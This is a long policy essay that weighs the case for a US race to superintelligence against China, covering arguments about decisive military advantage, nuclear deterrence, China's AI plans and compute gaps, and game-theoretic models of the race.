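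He then argues that superintelligence could produce a lead of that size very quickly. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. An army that began with horses and rifles would have modern tanks in a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. Robots would automate the factories too, so the leader would have more weapons as well as better ones. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage would not require godlike advances.

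At that pace, each calendar year brings at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would recreate the gap between the coalition and Iraq. This fits Aschenbrenner's estimate that "a year or two or three" could be enough. He also thinks it plausible that "mere months" could be decisive, but three months at the same pace would bring only two and a half years of progress. To bring 20, military technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as it used to. His case for the shorter lead relies instead on the leading side having greatly superhuman AI while the other side's is still roughly human. The leading side might then strike at once, by hacking the other side's armed forces, threatening its leaders with small drones, or using new biological weapons.

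The comparison with Iraq leaves out two differences. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's lead in 1991 was in equipment that factories had already built and soldiers had trained with, whereas a lead in AI is at first a lead in designs.

### How wide the gap would have to be

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it undermined nuclear retaliation and also brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If capability rises gradually, other states can keep up by starting their own projects, or they can interfere with the leader's. Katzke and Futerman think a gradual rise is more likely than a leap if AI spreads through economies as the machinery of the Industrial Revolution did. They add that a country might gain its advantage from AGI by using it throughout its economy rather than by leading its development.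 The Commission set AGI as its goal, so its recommendation depends on a jump from AGI to superintelligence, though the recommendation never mentions one.

"Extremely rapid" has to mean rapid compared with the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the same view in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and sees no threshold that a country could win by crossing a week before its rival. The leader's advantage depends on the gap in capability, which is determined by the lead in months and how much AI improves each month. If AI research everywhere runs twice as fast, a country that stays six months behind is missing what used to be a year's progress.

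An intelligence explosion could widen the gap further, which Delaney considers the main reason to expect a decisive advantage. Whoever automates AI research first could turn a small lead into a large one, then use it to hamper the rival's AI work and build economic and military strength. He thinks chips and algorithms can still improve a lot, so the process could go a long way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why the gap might stay small. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing gains, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own system on the answers that the leader's system gives to ordinary customers, or steal the leader's model. They put the AI companies of 2025 at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where the top level means holding off a determined state, and doubt that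 anyone could reach the top in a few months. Delaney replies that a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and China is short of them.

It is still unclear how wide the gap would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI might find better algorithms fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that it might help companies defend their models. They add that an intelligence explosion would make it more likely that people lose control of the system, in which case no country would have the advantage.

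### Nuclear retaliation

A country has a second-strike capability if it could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that as long as this capability survives, AI could bring very large economic and military gains without letting one nuclear power dominate another. If AI destroyed it, they think one state could gain unrivalled power to coerce others. The most direct way to destroy it, Lalwani explains, is a "splendid first strike" on the rival's whole arsenal, for which the attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher.

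Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence would make this possible. In *Situational Awareness* he describes sensors that could locate the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones that could slip across a border and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As a present-day example he cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly shot down 99 per cent. That rate would not be good enough against nuclear weapons, because three missiles in 300 would still get through and each could wreck a city.

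This need for near-perfection is Delaney's main argument against a decisive advantage. A country can cut its nuclear command off from outside networks so hackers can't reach it, and an attempt to jam or break every launcher would probably miss some, which might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. He also distinguishes an advantage that lets a country get its way from one that lets it do so with almost no harm to itself. Aschenbrenner claims the second, since he expects the leading country to destroy a rival's forces without significant casualties. With only the first, a president might be able to defeat China but decline to for fear of losing American cities.

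A related premise is that China would expect to lose its government or its standing as a great power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney puts the chance of this at about 70 per cent. The estimate is of what China would expect, not of what would happen, but that expectation could shape Chinese policy even if it were mistaken.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, agrees with Aschenbrenner but proposes a more modest mechanism. It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The country leading in AI could then afford the huge infrastructure that a disarming strike requires, while a country with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, similarly concludes that nuclear weapons only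 give a state more time, which it could not use well enough to save itself without a comparable AI base.

Both arguments assume the follower stays far behind while the leader builds. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, as Aschenbrenner predicts, a rival would have until about the mid-2030s to build its own.

### What happened with electricity

Even a much better weapon is of little use until armed forces have it in quantity and know how to use it. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that AI will change military power much as electricity did, slowly and largely through industry. It classes both as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring their full benefit only when people redesign other things around them. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came later, when they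 rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

Armed forces were no quicker. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet first carried radio sets in 1900, and Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to work it into its operations, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

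The pioneers did not always benefit most, either. Russia had advanced electric mines in the nineteenth century and in 1904 became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in battle. But it had few electrical engineers and relied on foreign firms for important parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans listened in on its marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. To check that Russia was not just backward in general, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which required a much narrower set of skills. The Russian navy came far closer to matching the British in submarines.

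If AI follows this pattern, the country with the most AI engineers and the strongest AI industry gains the advantage, and having the best laboratory matters less. The advantage could still be large and lasting, because Ding and Dafoe don't think laggards necessarily catch up. But it would arrive late. If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it might not transform warfare until around the 2050s.

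That date now looks too late. Ding and Dafoe allowed that countries may be adopting new technologies faster than they used to, and that AI, unlike electricity, can act by itself. AGI, by definition, could do nearly all the thinking involved in redesigning a factory or training an electrician. But it would not remove the need to build the factory, test the weapon and win over the admirals. Even Anthropic, which has reason to think highly of its technology, expects robotics to advance quickly after AI learns to improve itself but doesn't expect an immediate change in industrial production. The slowest step limits the whole process, as it does at Anthropic, where AI now writes so much code that the people reviewing it have become the bottleneck.

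Slow adoption matters more for some of Aschenbrenner's weapons than for others. A superhuman hacker needs no factory and could strike within days, but hacking is the attack that an isolated nuclear command resists best. Thousands of interceptors and millions of drones might disarm a nuclear power more thoroughly, but someone has to manufacture them first. A lead of a few months is therefore much less likely to be decisive against China than a lead of several years.

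### If the advantage is large but not decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that without a decisive advantage there is no race in the proper sense, because there is no finish line. Countries compete to have bigger economies, but nobody speaks of a GDP race, since no level of GDP ends the competition. Losing is also much less frightening, because the leader could not dominate all the other countries, at least if they acted together, and they might eventually catch up.

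Aschenbrenner reasons the same way about lesser technologies. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that leading in stealth or hypersonic missiles is highly desirable but not strictly necessary, because a country that falls behind in one can make up for it elsewhere. His case for treating AI differently depends on the claim that superintelligence can't be offset in this way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the effect on the game with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone (T) is worth 4, mutual restraint (R) 3, a mutual race (P) 2 and holding back alone (S) 0. They lower P to 1 because a race is dangerous, and T to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. T now equals R, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

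This result is weaker than it sounds, because with these numbers a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races. Even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore tip the choice towards racing. But the choice also depends heavily on how bad it would be to come second. They left S, the payoff for coming second, at 0, although by their own reasoning second place is less terrible when the winner can't dominate the loser. If S rose above 1, holding back would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did.

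Arriving late could still be quite bad. Nuclear weapons protect a country's own territory better than they protect its allies, and a large lead in AI might decide a conventional war over Taiwan. The United States would then have good reason to spend heavily on getting the lead. But because it could recover from arriving six months late, it could weigh each gain in speed against the cost and the danger, as it does with other weapons. Katzke and Futerman think most American politicians already want something like this, a general technological advantage over China. They also think the country can pursue it without racing to superintelligence.

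## Is China running the same race?

The case for racing assumes that a rival is racing to AGI or soon will be. The games in the first section all require a second player with known preferences, but the Commission and Aschenbrenner both wrote far more about what China could do than about what its leaders want.

### What the advocates offered as evidence

When the Commission's report came out in November 2024, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and found none. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

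Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commissioners wrote several times about "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5). They confused the chatbot with the models behind it, and they described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These errors suggest that nobody who knew the technology well checked the text, but they aren't evidence about what China wants.

The missing evidence matters more because the Commission, which exists to study China, wanted an American crash programme and so had every reason to publish good evidence of a Chinese one. Lovely therefore counts the absence of such evidence as evidence against a Chinese race, though he doesn't claim to know that China isn't racing. His inference is fair for public sources, but the commissioners may have known of classified material that they couldn't publish.

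People who believed China was racing to build AGI often quoted a 2017 State Council plan that aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lovely pointed out that the plan also aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by then, which was close to what commercial forecasters already expected. A government that expected to automate nearly all mental work soon would presumably have set a higher target. But the plan came out five years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders believed in 2024.

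Like Kuiken, who advised assuming that China could surprise the United States, Aschenbrenner argues from precaution. In Situational Awareness he discusses what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, which implies that in June 2024 he didn't think it had. He argues that China could still compete. It could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and could steal the algorithms it lacked. He compares China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He admits that Beijing might stifle AI with regulation to protect the Party, but he wouldn't count on it.

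### What Beijing has written since

In March 2026 China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities up to 2030. The government promises in it to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, this is the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium's analysts think the cautious verb "explore" may mean that Beijing doubts whether enlarging today's models is the only way to reach AGI, or that it doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. The American Commission had put AGI first, but in China's 140-page plan it gets less than half a sentence, as the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out.

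There is also a dispute about how to translate 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI", a system with many uses. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts the weaker meaning for the 2017 plan but not for the new one, because the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately. This is good evidence that the drafters had something beyond current models in mind, but it doesn't show how much they want it.

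Most of the plan's AI content is about using the technology. German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing prioritises broad deployment across the economy over an exclusive focus on the frontier. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reaches a similar view, noting that many passages repeat, almost word for word, the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, a government programme for spreading AI through industry and society. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the planners do promise "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. However, a country could lead in all of those fields without trying to build AGI.

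Johnson (2025) disagrees with those who think China wants only applications. In Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, he argues that the Party's strategy combines frontier breakthroughs, which would give it sovereign control of general intelligence, with wide use, which would keep its rule legitimate. He traces local AGI initiatives in Beijing and several provinces back to 2020, and he thinks the AI+ plan made "AGI-linked" targets national policy. But the Chinese AI scholar Gong Ke told a panel at Davos that the AI+ document doesn't mention AGI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Both could be right if Johnson means targets for technologies he regards as steps towards AGI, but then the plan supports him only if one already accepts his interpretation of it.

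Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a Chinese industry that talks less about AGI than its American counterpart and competes on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. It names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. These exceptions matter because the American push for AGI also began with a few companies rather than the state. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that American companies are the ones racing. Spending figures are at least consistent with this. According to Brookings, the four largest American technology companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, while Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that urges the United States to stay ahead, puts the Chinese state's investment in AI and chips at tens of billions.

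Beijing most plausibly wants both AGI and wide use of AI, but gives most of its attention to wide use and treats AGI as something to investigate, while a few Chinese companies pursue AGI in earnest. Helberg's statement that China "is racing" went beyond the public evidence in 2024, and it still does. It is easier to believe now than it was then that China will soon be racing.

Anthropic argues that China could more than make up for slightly weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster than the United States does. This contest differs from the one the Commission described, and the United States could lose it even if it built AGI first. But Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that embedding AI everywhere so quickly could speed up social unrest in China.

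### How far behind China is

By late 2026 researchers had measured China's distance from the United States in at least three ways.

The first is the quality of models on general tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the score of the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, and finds the date when a proprietary model first matched it on the same index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor stood at 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its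 own index, found an average gap of four months between open and closed models since January 2026.

These figures compare only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true American lead could be longer. It could also be shorter. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary, and a measure of open-weight models would miss those.

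The second measure is skill at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that closed models had been as good six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AISI, reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the gap widened again over the summer. A longer lead in hacking than in general ability would matter to Aschenbrenner's argument because hacking is the form of attack that needs no new factories.

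The third is computing power, where the difference is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite photographs of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They put the site at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s early in 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

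ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the national total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has only about 3 per cent of that, so comparing two buildings doesn't show the gap between the countries. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips Huawei makes provide about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's. That ratio exaggerates the gap between the countries, because China also has imported and smuggled chips and rents computing power from Western cloud companies, while Nvidia sells to customers outside the United States.

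How China has distributed its chips may also hint at its aims. By August 2026 the Horinger site had received about 11 per cent of Huawei's stock of 910C chips, and Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably gather its scarce chips in one place, and none of these sites seems to hold such a concentration. This is weak evidence, since a developer can spread a training run over several sites.

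### Why the two gaps point in different directions

China can stay within months of the best American models on far fewer chips partly because following takes less computing power than leading. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In April 2026, USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) reported accusations of large-scale distillation against Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of this practice, loopholes in export controls and real talent. That explanation fits the numbers, but Anthropic has an interest in it because it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls.

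If this is right, Chinese companies need three months to reach a level that someone else has already reached. That suggests an American sprint would also speed up China's progress, with China following behind, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies could reach a new level first.

Computing power also determines how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many copies of a finished model a country can put to work. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion requires vast numbers of automated researchers, all of which need chips. If China and the United States had the same model but the United States had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many automated researchers. A country with fewer chips that is three months behind on a leaderboard might therefore fall much further behind once AI does most of the research.

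People can cite the models to show that the race is tight, or the chips to show that America has time to be careful. Neither figure settles the matter alone, because the American advantage in chips turns into a long lead in models only if copying becomes harder. Anthropic believes that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. However, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories have learned to live with the chip shortage, though they have less computing power and must spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips.

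Aschenbrenner's forecast about China has been only half right. He expected electricity, not chips, to limit the largest data centres, which would have favoured China. Huawei has plenty of electricity but not enough good chips. He was closer to right in expecting China to keep up by taking American laboratories' discoveries, although the accusations so far concern copying a model's answers more than stealing its algorithms.

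### Can a call for a race start one?

In July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin (2024), argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that the essays would help to bring about the rivalry they described. He relies on securitisation theory, a school of thought in international relations which holds that a problem becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience agrees. For example, people expect a country to respond militarily to a missile that kills five of its people, but not to a power station across the border whose air pollution kills ten of them a year.

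Once Americans regard AGI in this way, Futerman argues, the government will do things it would otherwise reject, and a race will begin "even if there is no real competitor". Governments that believe they are in a race also stop trusting each other enough to cooperate. He adds that if AGI needs trillions of dollars, as Aschenbrenner thinks, perhaps nobody will pay for it unless a government decides that national survival is at stake. Without such a decision, AGI might be much further off for both countries.

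He draws historical support from a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears on how great powers have dealt with threats to all humanity, from nuclear weapons to the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that cooperation tended to fail when governments put the survival of the nation ahead of the survival of the species. The cases don't prove that talk of national survival caused the failures, because governments may talk that way when their interests really do conflict.

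Stephen Clare made a similar objection in a reply to Futerman. He thought Futerman's essay treated the choice as one between narratives and left out incentives. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, China's leaders have a reason to want it whatever Americans write.

The dates don't settle the argument. AGI entered the Five-Year Plan 16 months after the Commission called for a race, which fits Futerman's theory. But if Johnson is right about the local initiatives, some Chinese officials were interested in AGI four years before that call. In that case, American alarm may have strengthened the interest but can't have created all of it.

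Kuiken and Aschenbrenner would reply that a country that waits for proof of a rival's effort may get it too late. Beijing can move fast, and Trivium's analysts note that the Five-Year Plan included AI agents even though they had become popular only a few months before it appeared. If superintelligence followed AGI within a year, an American government that began to respond only when it discovered a Chinese crash programme might never make up the lost time.

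This is a strong argument for preparing, but a weaker one for announcing a race. The United States could secure its laboratories, plan a crash programme and watch for a Chinese one without telling Beijing that it intends to win. Some signs of a Chinese programme would be hard to hide. Cottier and Bye could see in commercial satellite pictures that builders had cleared villages for data centres at Horinger and that the cooling fans were turning. But satellite pictures can't show a better algorithm, so some risk of surprise would remain.

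### The German bomb, 1939 to 1945

The Manhattan Project began from a fear of this kind. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months German officials had physicists studying its uses. Einstein warned Roosevelt in a 1939 letter that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, and after 1940 it controlled the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors. Given what they knew, the scientists who had fled Hitler for Britain and America were reasonable to fear that he might well get the bomb first.

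Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of most of the research. That June, Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who granted the physicists modest support but ordered no crash programme. They spent the rest of the war trying to build an experimental reactor. Their last attempt, in a cellar under the town of Haigerloch in early 1945, never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, so nearly all of the American effort took place after Germany had decided against a crash programme of its own.

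The Allies took more than two years to become sure of this. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large programme, but American officials wanted firmer proof. They got it in November 1944 from Alsos, a mission that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg, Alsos found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

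By then the project had other reasons to continue. Japan was still fighting, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September that they might use the bomb against it. The United States had already spent most of the $2 billion the project would cost, and some officials were thinking about the advantage a bomb would give over the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The first test came in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

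Futerman cites the American effort after Germany's failure as an example of how easily a security establishment wrongly believes it is in a race. Kuiken could reasonably answer that in 1941 nobody in Washington knew what Germany would decide, and that wrongly assuming there was no race could have lost the war. Both points are fair, because the project stayed the same even as the evidence changed between 1941 and 1944. American work spurred on the Soviet Union rather than Germany, whose scientists had little idea of its scale. Soviet spies reported on the project from the inside, and two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme of his own.

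## Do the calls describe a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken?

Neither the Commission nor Aschenbrenner names the game between the United States and China, but their critics do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and call it "a central tenet" of that view that racing is the dominant strategy. Katzke and Futerman suggest more cautiously that advocates "might be implicitly relying on a prisoner's dilemma". A critic's label is weak evidence of what an advocate believes, so any ranking of the advocates' payoffs must be inferred from their own words. Most of this evidence comes from Aschenbrenner, who wrote about treaties, close races and how the contest would end. The Commission discussed none of these when it recommended an AGI project.

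### Why Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that any government that took AGI seriously enough to worry about its dangers would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake, so it would be most tempted to race when it had most reason to stop. He also thinks "breakout" would be too easy. In arms control, this means abandoning an agreement, often in secret, and building the forbidden weapon before the other parties can react.

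Aschenbrenner explains the problem in a footnote about nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts, but each kept thousands of warheads. If one side had cheated by building more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a country that secretly rebuilt some could overpower every other country. Aschenbrenner thinks agreements made during rapid technological change are fragile for the same reason, and he cites the naval limits that followed the First World War. If a lead of a few months in AGI were decisive, a country could overpower the others by running one secret crash programme.

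The first of the two questions that tell the games apart is what a country would do if it were sure its rival would hold back. A treaty gives each side grounds to expect restraint from the other, but Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to race would still be "too great". That puts T above R for both countries. He also mentions the fear that others will give in, but fear alone would fit a trust dilemma, in which nervous countries break agreements they would rather keep. His argument points to a prisoner's dilemma only because he thinks countries would want to cheat even if they felt safe.

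He is more direct about how a mutual race (P) compares with holding back alone (S). If the United States were only two months ahead of China, he writes, it would "almost certainly race, no holds barred" through its own intelligence explosion. He considers this very dangerous, but he also thinks that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, which makes holding back alone worse. With T above R and P above S, racing is the dominant strategy. The treaty argument treats the two countries alike, so he presumably expects China to reason the same way.

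### Catching a cheat in time

Katzke and Futerman reply that inspection doesn't have to be perfect. They think both countries would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, so each would cheat only if it suspected the other of cheating. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. A country would then do better to keep the agreement as long as it thought there was more than one chance in nine that the other was keeping it too. This doesn't directly answer Aschenbrenner's argument, because it assumes that countries prefer mutual restraint, while he implies that they would rather race alone.

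A treaty could survive even with his ranking if inspectors caught cheats early enough. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, T is 5, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. With those payoffs, a country that cheats gets 5 if its rival notices too late, but only 2 if the rival notices in time to race as well. Keeping the treaty is worth 3, so cheating is worse on average if the chance of being caught in time is above two thirds.

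Much therefore depends on how long a breakout takes. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see, and that whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could catch what satellites miss. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far less computing power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms to bring superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run. Aschenbrenner has the stronger case if the decisive step is a better algorithm running in an existing data centre, because inspectors might see nothing unusual until it was too late.

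A later formal model supports part of Aschenbrenner's pessimism. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries race to AGI even though they expect a net loss, because leading is still better than following. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work there, since a promise to pause doesn't change the payoffs. But this conclusion is about promises, while Aschenbrenner rejects "any sort of arrangement". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want agreements with penalties that leave a violator worse off than complying would, which does change the payoffs. Rejecting these agreements too requires arguing that nobody could detect a breach or impose the penalty in time.

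### How the race is supposed to end

Aschenbrenner's plan for the end of the race works only if China has different preferences. In *The Project* he left it unclear whether his offer to share the benefits of superintelligence in return for restraint would extend to China. In *Situational Awareness* he extends the offer to China and adds a promise not to interfere in its affairs. He writes that once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win", China will know that it can't win and that "their only option is to come to the table".

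China does have another option, which is to refuse and keep racing. Aschenbrenner must therefore be assuming that it would rather yield (S) than race on (P). That is how a player in a game of chicken ranks the two, and it reverses the ranking implied by his argument against treaties. Put in terms of the two questions, his text implies these answers:

| | Sure the rival holds back | Sure the rival races |
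|---|---|---|
| United States | Race | Race |
| China, while the race is close | Race | Race |
| China, once it is clearly losing | Race | Hold back |

The last stage is an asymmetric game, in which the United States ranks its payoffs T, R, P, S and China ranks them T, R, S, P. With the same four numbers as before, and the American payoff first, it looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
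|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 2 | 2, 0 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing. It gets 5 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if China races. China can predict that the United States will race, so it holds back, which gives it 2 rather than 0. This is the outcome Aschenbrenner predicts, in which the United States gets its best result and China its third best. It is the only Nash equilibrium, because in each of the other three cells at least one country could gain by changing its move.

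If China instead ranks the outcomes as the United States does, it gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing when the United States races. It therefore races too, which produces the mutual race of the prisoner's dilemma. The American payoff falls from 5 to 2, even though American preferences and the American move haven't changed. The plan's success therefore depends on whether China considers a mutual race worse than holding back while the United States races.

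Aschenbrenner's claims may be consistent, because a growing American lead could change that comparison. Suppose China values winning at 5, racing to the end and losing at 0, and the American deal at 2. It will race on if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. In an even race, racing on is worth 2.5, so China refuses the deal. If its chance falls to 20 per cent, racing on is worth only 1, so it accepts. China's preferences are the same in both cases, but it behaves like a player in a prisoner's dilemma when the race is close and like a player in chicken when it is far behind. A more generous deal would have the same effect as a longer American lead.

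But Aschenbrenner also wants to use the lead to slow down. He suggests that the United States might delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe, which would improve China's chances. That could lead to the case Roussel and colleagues describe, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, the reverse of the ending Aschenbrenner wants. He recognizes this problem in *The Project*, where he imagines officials considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the American model and is racing ahead with it. The lead would have to be long enough that China still thought it was beaten after the United States had used part of it to slow down.

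The matrix also leaves out sabotage and war. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. They think he also assumes that it could then intimidate China into a deal, or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They call this combination "a tall order". Aschenbrenner does foresee "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects, and gives them as one reason to offer China a deal.

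### Would the United States keep racing?

China yields in the asymmetric game because it believes that the United States will race whatever China does. In ordinary chicken, a driver can win by throwing away the steering wheel. China would gain nothing from a similar commitment to race, since the United States prefers a collision to swerving.

That is a strong assumption about the United States, and some of what Aschenbrenner writes makes it harder to believe. He warns that even if America narrowly won the race, the victory would probably be "pyrrhic", because the struggle would have brought the world to the brink of self-destruction. Someone who believed this might prefer second place. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which ranks P above S. Katzke and Futerman quote the opposite view from Arthur Compton, a leading physicist of the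 Manhattan Project, who thought slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking a bomb test that might ignite the atmosphere.

If American leaders agreed with Compton, both countries would rank the outcomes as in chicken. The game would again have an equilibrium in which China races and the United States yields. An American president could still threaten to race on, but he would not want to carry out the threat. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* identifies this as a weakness in explanations of the Cold War peace that rely on chicken. Those explanations have to assume that each superpower is rational when the other deters it but irrational when it threatens mutual destruction.

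### What "first mover" settles

The Commission's recommendation gives no reason for the race, but the chapter that contains it, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), opens with a general one. The Commission argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power in its favour and gain economically far into the century. It applies this argument to quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. At a hearing on the report, Kuiken applied the same argument to AGI. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said that if China reached it first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", so racing to the front was imperative.

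A first-mover advantage means that arriving first is better than arriving second, so T is greater than S. But this is true in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the trust dilemma, so it can't show which of them the Commission had in mind.

Kuiken's remark narrows the choice a little. He told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI, so he was presumably advising the United States to race against a China that was already racing. That puts P above S and rules out chicken, at least for the United States. He didn't say what the country should do if it were sure that China would hold back. Someone who preferred mutual restraint to victory, but didn't trust China, could have made the same statement. Kuiken's warning that China might surprise the United States at any time would fit a trust dilemma rather well, since in that game doubt about the rival is reason enough to race.

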